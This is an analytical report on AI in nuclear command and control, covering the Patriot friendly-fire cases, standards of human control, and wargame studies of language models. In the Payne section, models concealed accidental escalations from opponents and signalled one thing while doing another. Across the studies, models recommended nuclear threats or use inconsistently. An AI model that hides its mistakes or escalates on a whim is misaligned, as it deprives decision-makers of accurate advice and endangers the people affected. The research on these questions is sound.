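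The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the battery had followed its self-defence rules when it fired at the Tornado, according to a British ministerial statement (Hansard, 2004). Contributing factors included the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also found that the crew had acted within existing procedures. Military investigators attributed the shootdown of the F/A-18 to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

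The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot system as a whole and found that its operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. As with nuclear warning, hostile objects were so rare that even a very low error rate could produce a disaster.

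Other safeguards were weak. The electronic identification system had already performed poorly in exercises. Links with other air-defence systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone", with little outside information to contradict its display.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem back to years before the war. Hawley, an Army human-factors researcher, found that operational tests had exposed the system's classification errors, but operator training never included this information. Units practised routines instead of judgement and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let other skills atrophy. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators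 too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

The board counted eight of the Patriot system's nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so slowing the system down to allow more human checks would have risked letting missiles through. Nuclear command has more layers of review and more time than a Patriot battery, but its staff also rehearse for a threat they almost never encounter, using systems they rarely see fail.

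### Three formulas for human control

Officials and campaigners use several phrases for the human role, and these phrases set different requirements. The last column applies each phrase to a case in which a President orders a strike because of a false AI summary.

| Formula | What it requires | How to check it | The President's mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must act before a system's output takes effect | Inspect the design and logs for any way to bypass the person | Complies |
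| Meaningful human control | Usually, that the person understands the situation, has time to judge and can intervene | Test whether staff notice errors in realistic exercises | Probably does not comply |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | As much judgement over the use of force as officials consider suitable for the weapon | Read the official reviews and their reasons | Depends on the officials' standard, if the rule applies at all |

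"Human in the loop" is the easiest standard to check and the least demanding. "Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a briefing paper on it for United Nations talks in 2016. It addresses the real problem better but has no agreed definition. Directive 3000.09's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," lets officials treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone, which is reasonable. But outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has met that standard without seeing its reviews.

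Hawley's work on the Patriot offers a more practical definition, under which soldiers must make the final firing decision and uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation doesn't count. Examiners could test this by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the staff catch. If staff caught all 30 planted errors, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would require them to catch about 300 out of 300. Even then, the result would cover only errors like the planted ones, and people who know they are in an exercise may be more alert than usual.

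Rival governments could not run such tests on each other, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they may have no way to verify human control at all. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports on AI-assisted tools in nuclear operations and for independent audits. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A companion feature in the same issue discusses how to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

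### Making oversight work

The most valuable protection is information that doesn't pass through the model. In 1979, officers could tell that NORAD's display was wrong because they received some sensor data directly. Maintaining that direct access means paying for extra communication lines and for people who can read the data, even though their work will look redundant almost every day. Without regular practice, they would lose the skill, as the Patriot crews did.

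The order in which officers see information may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs against automation bias make users think critically and verify the output. A display could ask an officer to assess a track before revealing the model's label. This would add seconds, which is acceptable for most tracks but harder to justify when hundreds appear at once.

All of these checks take time, and Rautenbach proposes changing nuclear policy to allow more of it. The United States could move away from launching on warning, or take its silo-based missiles off high alert. Either change would help at every stage in the table, whatever software the military used. Such a change is also the hardest measure to adopt, because defenders of prompt launch think giving up the option would weaken deterrence.

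A warning system can show its uncertainty, but this is easy to do badly. A President who sees a score of 97% may take it as a 97% chance of attack, although even an excellent detector's alarms can be false 99 times out of 100. The display should include how often similar alarms have been false and which sensors are not sending data. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

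After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Instructors training nuclear staff could insert a false track or leave a key report out of a summary without warning. They should also include cases in which the model's output is surprising but right. Otherwise officers might learn to reject every unexpected output, including a correct warning that an apparent attack is only a software fault.

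Officers also need the right to ignore the tool. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and teaching individuals about automation bias would not fix that. Incentives can have the same effect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could say it had followed procedure, but an officer who wrongly dismissed an alarm would have no such defence. Petrov took that risk in 1983 when he reported his computer's alert as false. Commanders could protect officers who question a model's output in good faith and record their reasons. That protection should also cover doubts about reassuring outputs, but such doubts should justify only further checks, never acting on a hunch.

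None of these measures will help people who don't know that a model was involved. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and a commander would know which paragraphs to check against the original reports. But the requirement would be hard to enforce, because an analyst several offices away may paste a model's summary into a report and forget to mention it.

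## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If a language model's draft can reach a nuclear briefing without readers being told its source, it matters what such models tend to recommend. Several research teams have tested this by describing an invented crisis to a model and recording the move it makes as a leader or recommends as an adviser. None of them tested software that any military uses for nuclear command. Their results show how general-purpose models answer certain kinds of questions and how much the answers change with the question.

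### Two experiments from 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a wargame with eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences, which went into the next day's prompt. The researchers scored each action by its severity:

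score = 2ˣ − 4

Here x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack, so the scores run from −2 to 60.

The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and in some runs escalation rose unpredictably by more than half in a single day. In the neutral starting situation, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 chose nuclear attacks in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them about 7% of the time. One of its written explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody would sell that version as a product, but the gap suggests that a model's restraint depends heavily on this later training.

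*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US President during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts. The game offered 21 possible actions over two moves, none of them nuclear.

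GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions as often as the experts did, within statistical error. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets.

In the simulated discussions, the advisers hardly argued with each other, and whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that used such a model to rehearse a crisis and explore how different foreign leaders might react could get much the same reaction for each leader.

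### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave newer models the nuclear options that the Taiwan game lacked. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

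On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose actions from a ladder of 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each step a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see, with the first nuclear strike at 450. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

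In 95% of the games, at least one model reached 450 or higher. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use and concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back. But his count probably overstates nuclear use, because two of the steps above 450 are threats to destroy cities. A model that jumped straight to one of these would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any.

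Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game in which each side believed the other was about to strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation (a final warning in one game, several strikes on military targets in the other), and an accident turned that choice into full-scale nuclear war.

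GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. Payne suggests that its training makes it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that reluctance. But the deadline games also had more alarming scripts. One told the model that its enemy might launch within hours and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo and then said that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the wording as much as to the deadlines.

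The rules also give a player who wants to win good reason to use nuclear weapons. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead ends the game. Threats against cities count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. A nuclear exchange wears down both sides' forces, but one side can still win, and mutual destruction occurs only if both choose all-out war on the same turn.

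They also help to explain why no model ever chose any of the eight steps involving a concession. Conceding in this game loses ground and gains nothing in return, though in a real crisis a concession may be what lets both countries survive.

Payne also reports that nuclear threats seldom worked. His figures depend on what he counts:

| What one side did | How often the other side de-escalated next turn |
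|---|---|
| Any action at the nuclear level (125 or above) | 25% of 268 cases |
| Actions at 450 or above, main text | 18% |
| Actions at 450 or above, appendix | 14% (4 of 28 cases) |
| An explicit threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that" | 27% of 285 cases |

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The last row doesn't establish this, because the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. It is also hard to tell what the threats achieved without knowing how often unthreatened opponents backed down.

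Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts included a reminder that the models could tell the other side about them. No model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate any rate precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain why no model disclosed an accident in any of the 46 turns that had one. The omission matters because a leader whose forces had fired by mistake would need an adviser to suggest telling the other side.

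### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a huge number of short questions instead of a few long games. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI. Rivera and colleagues noted that Scale AI works on military decision systems based on language models for the US government, so the company has a commercial interest in how the Pentagon judges such models. This is a reason to check the results, and the team has published its scenarios, prompts and responses so that others can do so.

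Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the decision-maker represented and adding sentences that changed the framing. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, four from American developers and four from Chinese ones, and collected 380,560 responses.

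For each escalation prompt, the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of responses with either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of responses recommended a threat, while under 2% recommended nuclear use. Claude never recommended use. Gemini did so most often, at 1.9%, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Recommending a threat is not necessarily a mistake, since the scenarios involve nuclear-armed states in serious trouble and a human planner might well list a threat among the options. The researchers worry that using models that suggest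 nuclear threats this readily as advisers could help make such threats seem normal.

GLM and DeepSeek, the two models that made the most threats, are Chinese, and an American command is unlikely to use them. The results for Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, and the consistency of those results, would be more useful to a Pentagon official.

### Asking the same question five times

Because the researchers asked each question five times, they could check whether a model agreed with itself:

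| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer all five times | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43% sounds worse than it is, because five identical answers in a row is a strict test. At least four answers matched on 67% of the prompts, and at least three on about 85%. If the most common answer came up only twice on the rest, it accounted for this share of all responses:

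(0.43 × 5 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.15 × 2) / 5 ≈ 0.79

A model gave its usual answer about four times in five. Many of the differences between runs were small, such as recommending a threat of conventional force in one run and its use in another. But on 11% of the prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether their prompt was one of these.

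Part of the variation comes from the settings. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature would have made the output more repeatable by reducing the randomness in the choice of each word. They also shuffled the order of the options each time, but this probably explains little of the disagreement about escalation. The models picked each of the five positions between about 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if order had no effect. Order mattered more for the arms control questions, where Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time.

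Consistency is also a different quality from restraint. Gemini was the steadiest model and the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

### Which country is asking, and in what words

The share of nuclear recommendations varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, which had the lowest rate. Some of this variation may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of responses the researchers read, a quarter of those for China mentioned China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

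The low American figure is somewhat reassuring for an American commander seeking advice about American options, but a staff officer might just as easily ask a model what North Korea will do next. A model that predicts nuclear threats from North Korea three times as often as from the United States may be well informed or may reflect a stereotype, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against. A stereotype could make an ambiguous North Korean move look like the start of a nuclear attack.

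Framing mattered less. In two added sentences, the researchers told the models that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no statistically significant change for the other five models. When the researchers raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly. Most models did not follow such a strong hint, which is reassuring, but real officials could apply pressure in many other ways.

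The multiple-choice format leaves out much of what a good adviser would say, such as "ask the allies first" or "wait for more information". To test how much this mattered, the team repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 other responses. Most of the alternatives they suggested were close to a listed option with conditions attached, and only one contained a nuclear element.

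The fixed-choice format distorted the results more in arms control, where the only options were to cooperate or not. All 14 responses that rejected this choice proposed conditional cooperation, which is how most real treaties work. In the benchmark, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, but this may reflect the lack of a conditional option as much as the models' own tendencies. The escalation results are more reliable, though the same two people who wrote the scenarios also judged how closely the alternatives matched.

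### One model, three different pictures

A much simpler game shows how far the set-up can determine the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a non-nuclear country that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or morality. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances, and four of those launched in almost every run.

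GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and someone who had read only one of them would have a very different impression of it from someone who had read another:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise on one move in a game where launching always wins | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 open-ended games and 8 of 8 with a deadline |
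| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

The first row is open to interpretation. Taking the winning move in a board game with no victims is hardly a moral failure, and Touchent chose the game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But military staffs also play wargames and describe real problems in abstract terms. If a model treats one description of a problem as a game and another as a matter of life and death, it could give an officer opposite advice depending on the wording.

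Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the figures were 93% and 17%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing. This is plausible but hard to test without the training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less restrained in French than in English, launching in 100% of runs rather than 53% when it was already winning.

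A less noticed result in the same paper may matter more to an English-speaking military. In one test, Touchent kept the crisis the same but added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet to do all its thinking in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, whereas with a matching instruction to think in Japanese it was 37%. People writing prompts for a planning tool would not expect such an instruction to affect its nuclear advice.

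### Whether simple changes solve the problem

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, others might make it less so. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can control escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either the temperature or the prompt:

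| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt asks for private thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt asks for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. The unchanged model launched about six nuclear attacks over its ten simulations, and with the de-escalation prompt it launched none.

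These changes had large effects for very little effort, and anyone who deploys such a model should try them. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, and they say their findings apply only to that model. The improved versions still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly. Ten simulations without a nuclear attack are also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because testers could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one simulation in four.

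A bigger problem is the score itself, which measures how forceful the actions are but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether they serve the country's interests. A model that recommended disarmament every day would get an excellent score but would be a poor adviser to a country under attack. If a model de-escalates more after being told to think about de-escalation, that shows it follows instructions, which is useful, but not that its judgement has improved.

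Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which helps with only some kinds of error. In the benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts that had produced a non-nuclear answer in other runs, so a lower temperature might remove many of them. It would not help with the models that launched in nearly every run of Touchent's game, because launching was already their most probable answer. Elbaum and Panter mention an earlier study that ran seven models at a temperature of zero and still found that they differed widely. A low temperature could also hide a problem, since an officer who got the same answer five times might mistake the repetition for confidence.

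Prompts are not a dependable control either. In the Taiwan wargame, Lamparth and colleagues added the President's priorities to the briefing. This made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. The model may have been acting on the first priority, which was to protect American lives. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones follow instructions better, but users can also prompt a model to give aggressive advice.

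Simple changes weaken the claim that language models are bound to escalate. But they also partly confirm the concern that a model's advice can vary with wording nobody thought important, because fewer than 50 added words cut the escalation score by more than half. A command that relied on such a prompt would have to settle on the wording, test it with the exact model and documents in use, and stop staff from changing it under pressure.

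### The missing human comparison

None of the three 2026 studies compared the models with people, so they don't show whether a human adviser would do better. People also use nuclear weapons in wargames. They did so far less often in the games Falcone cites than the models did in Payne's simulations, but the rules were different, so a comparison would mean little. Jensen and colleagues have not yet collected experts' answers to the benchmark's questions, partly because experts might disagree with each other as much as the models did with themselves, but they recommend doing so in future work.

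Inconsistent advice from one model is harder to manage than disagreement between people. When two generals disagree, a commander can ask each for reasons and knows something about their records, but if he consults a model once, he sees one confidently worded answer and no sign that another run might have recommended something else. Showing several runs side by side would easily fix this, though a tired officer could then pick whichever answer matched what he already believed. It would be better to treat disagreement between runs as a sign that the question needs human judgment.

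The experiments also did not compare an officer working alone with the same officer working with a model. They all left out the human, who in practice would read the advice and might reject it, or might accept it too readily because of automation bias. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in a tenth of cases might do no harm if staff always caught the bad suggestions. A model could also do harm without mentioning nuclear weapons, by leaving a peaceful option off its list.

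The results also go out of date quickly. The most recent models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since released newer ones. The newer models could be more or less steady, and a military version with its own instructions and classified documents could differ from both the tested models and the newer ones. Researchers could use the benchmark's published prompts to put the same questions to the newer models and to experts.

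## Pressure between nuclear rivals, and the pledges of human control

A model that makes no mistakes can still raise the risk of nuclear war, because other governments respond to what they believe it can do. Those beliefs rest mostly on speeches, budgets and guesses. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising.

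### Fear of falling behind

Suppose the United States fields a warning model that works. Russian officials hear American commanders talk about "decision advantage", but they can't see the test results or the limits on how officers use the model. Afraid of facing a faster opponent, they order their own model and put it into service after three years of trials. Even if it gave no false alarms during the trials, by the rule of three they could only claim that it gives fewer than about one a year. The Russian model therefore puts Americans in more danger, even though the American model works.

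The public evidence for such a race is mostly rhetoric. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that President Trump has called for American victory in a "race" for "global dominance" in AI, but Trump was talking about the technology in general. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear operations are being given lower priority at the Pentagon, which is evidence against such a race.

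Using machine learning to warn of attacks also gives rivals less reason to race than other uses do. A better American warning system doesn't threaten anyone's missiles, so Russia would lose little by testing its own for ten more years. The pressure is much stronger when one side's gain is the other's loss, as with software that finds hidden weapons.

### Finding hidden weapons

Many second-strike weapons are kept on submarines or moved around on trucks, and they depend on staying hidden to survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* warns that if an adversary could locate the submarines by combining AI with advanced sensors, it might be more tempted to try to destroy them all in a first strike.

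The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. If it locates each one with probability q, and the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all n of them is:

P(all found) = qⁿ

| Chance of locating each submarine | One at sea | Four at sea | Ten at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A large fleet is fairly safe until tracking becomes almost perfect, but a country with one submarine at sea is exposed much sooner. The table probably overstates the large fleet's safety, because a method that finds one submarine is likely to find others of the same design. But the attacker would also have to destroy them all before any could fire, and a single surviving submarine could still devastate the attacker's cities.

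Few leaders would take that gamble. But the country being tracked doesn't know q and may prepare for the worst. It could send its forces out of their bases early in a crisis, let local commanders launch without further orders, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely, even if the country doing the tracking never meant to strike.

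It is unclear how soon any of this could happen. Shanahan, who considers constant AI surveillance of nuclear forces especially destabilising, writes about what it could do, and ChinaTalk lists transparent oceans among future capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that AI can't get around the laws of physics. Better analysis won't find a submarine that leaves no trace sensors can detect. Mobile missiles seem to be the more immediate problem because satellites can photograph them in the open, although decoys could make an attacker waste warheads on empty trucks.

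### The time a rival thinks it has

Faster analysis can reduce the time between spotting a weapon and hitting it, even if missiles fly no faster. If a launcher moves every 45 minutes and the other side needs an hour to get from a satellite image to a strike, the missiles will arrive after it has left. If software cuts that hour to 20 minutes, the launcher may still be there. Its crew would then have to move more often, or its leaders would have to be ready to fire sooner.

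A President might want the same software for the opposite reason, to have more time to think. Foreign officials would find it hard to tell which purpose it served, because a system that quickly assembles a picture of the enemy's forces is useful for both. If they respond by raising their alert level, the American system will detect the change, and American officers may take it as a sign of an attack. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a similar concern from a forum of nuclear-ban supporters, that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. This argument is based on incentives, and no experiment has measured how real leaders would react.

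Software could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it has no connection to nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders might expect a nuclear attack to follow.

### Attacks before launch

"Left of launch" means stopping a missile before it takes off. The term comes from timelines, where earlier events are on the left. Methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers.

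In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026), Daniel Boguslaw claims that AI is bringing such operations to nuclear targets. He says he examined government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, including a 2014 memo from the heads of the Army and Navy that he thinks contains the first public use of the term "left-of-launch". In the passage he quotes, they ask for a more affordable long-term approach to missile defence that would include "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense". The passage shows that senior officers wanted to develop these methods, but it doesn't mention AI.

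The rest of the argument depends more on inference. Boguslaw writes that the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to attack to prevent one. He then cites the precision of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and predicts that similar intelligence "may soon grease the wheels of preemptive strikes on nuclear capabilities". Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strikes provide little evidence about whether the same tools could find every Russian or Chinese missile, or whether a President would dare to rely on them.

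Boguslaw also treats the use of AI inside America's nuclear command as part of the same development as its use to help conventional forces attack another country's missiles. Each needs its own evidence, since the Pentagon could do either without the other.

A narrower version of his claim is credible. Software that finds conventional missile launchers can probably find nuclear ones too, and Falcone openly proposed using models to combine data on an adversary's mobile launchers. But the 2014 memo doesn't show that the United States is preparing AI-guided strikes on nuclear forces. That would take a plan, requirement or contract that names such targets.

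Rivals may not wait for that proof. A Chinese planner who has read the memo and watched the war in Iran could reasonably assume the worst. Cyber operations make this harder to manage, because a government that finds an intruder's code in its missile network may not be able to tell whether it is there to spy or to disable the missiles.

### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, was meant to ensure retaliation after a decapitation strike, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. In the usual account, someone in authority switches it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detect signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory and the system cannot reach the high command, launch authority passes to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

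Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from former Soviet officers and the writers who interviewed them. Its purpose and its broadcasting rockets are better established than how much choice the crew has. Engineers designed it long before modern machine learning, so it presumably followed written rules. There is no reliable public evidence that Russia has since added a learned model.

If the usual account is right, Perimeter is also more cautious than the American dead-hand proposal in one respect. It acts only after detecting nuclear explosions, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would act on warning of an attack. The sunlight that caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983 would not have met Perimeter's conditions.

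Simple arithmetic shows why such a system appeals to some states more than others:

P(retaliation) = P(weapons survive) × P(an order reaches them)

Suppose a hypothetical secure country has a 95% chance that its weapons survive an attack and a 90% chance that an order to retaliate gets through, so its chance of retaliating is about 86%. An automated backup that raises the second figure to 99% brings its chance of retaliating to 94%. A country that fears decapitation might put the two chances at 80% and 30%, which gives it a 24% chance of retaliating. A backup that raises the 30% to 90% brings that to 72%. If the backup carries the same risk of an accidental launch in both countries, the fearful one gains far more from it.

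Russia may be closer to the second country. ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview with Vaddi and McGuire says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't. Automation might even make a Russian leader more patient, because he has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning if he trusts that his forces will retaliate after his death. But radios and rockets can deliver an order without a machine-learning model to judge whether an attack has happened.

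### What governments have pledged

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that when he suggested a public commitment that year, Defense Department officials found the idea odd. He thinks the American pledge of human control got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials had more pressing things to argue about.

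Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge of human control later that year, according to Vaddi. American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, and Presidents Biden and Xi made one in November 2024. Vaddi says he wouldn't call it an agreement, but each government put much the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, and he counts that as a success by the standards of arms control with China.

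| Pledge | What people must control | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Not in the pledge itself |
| US, British and French working paper at the UN, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No |
| British policy | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times | Yes |
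| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |

The two pledges that cover "informing" don't mention AI. The one China joined does, but it covers only the final decision, so on a literal reading China could let a model produce the entire attack assessment without violating it.

The United States also passed up a chance to have other governments endorse the broader wording. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

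### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems won't autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution isn't legally binding, and Mexico's delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that it created no new mechanism.

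It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

The preamble quotes earlier pledges by the United States, China, Britain and France, so three of those governments voted against a text that cited their own promises. By some counts, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed to human control. These four have made pledges that anyone can look up. The other three would have to come from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and anyone using the figure should quote what those governments promised, because a remark in a debate that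 people should stay in charge is a weaker commitment than a published policy.

The three Western opponents objected in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They have a point, because the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament and related risk reduction, not for early warning. Switzerland made a similar criticism but voted in favour. Still, the resolution would allow an early-warning model as long as people control and oversee it, so the objection is more about balance than about any specific restriction.

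In the same statement, in October 2025, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration joined in this commitment, including the contested word "informing", which is the clearest sign that the American commitment survived the change of President. The statement carries less weight than a new order to the Pentagon would, because a French diplomat read it out and it came some seven months before Trump's June 2026 memorandum.

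Other governments had different reasons:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore research school.
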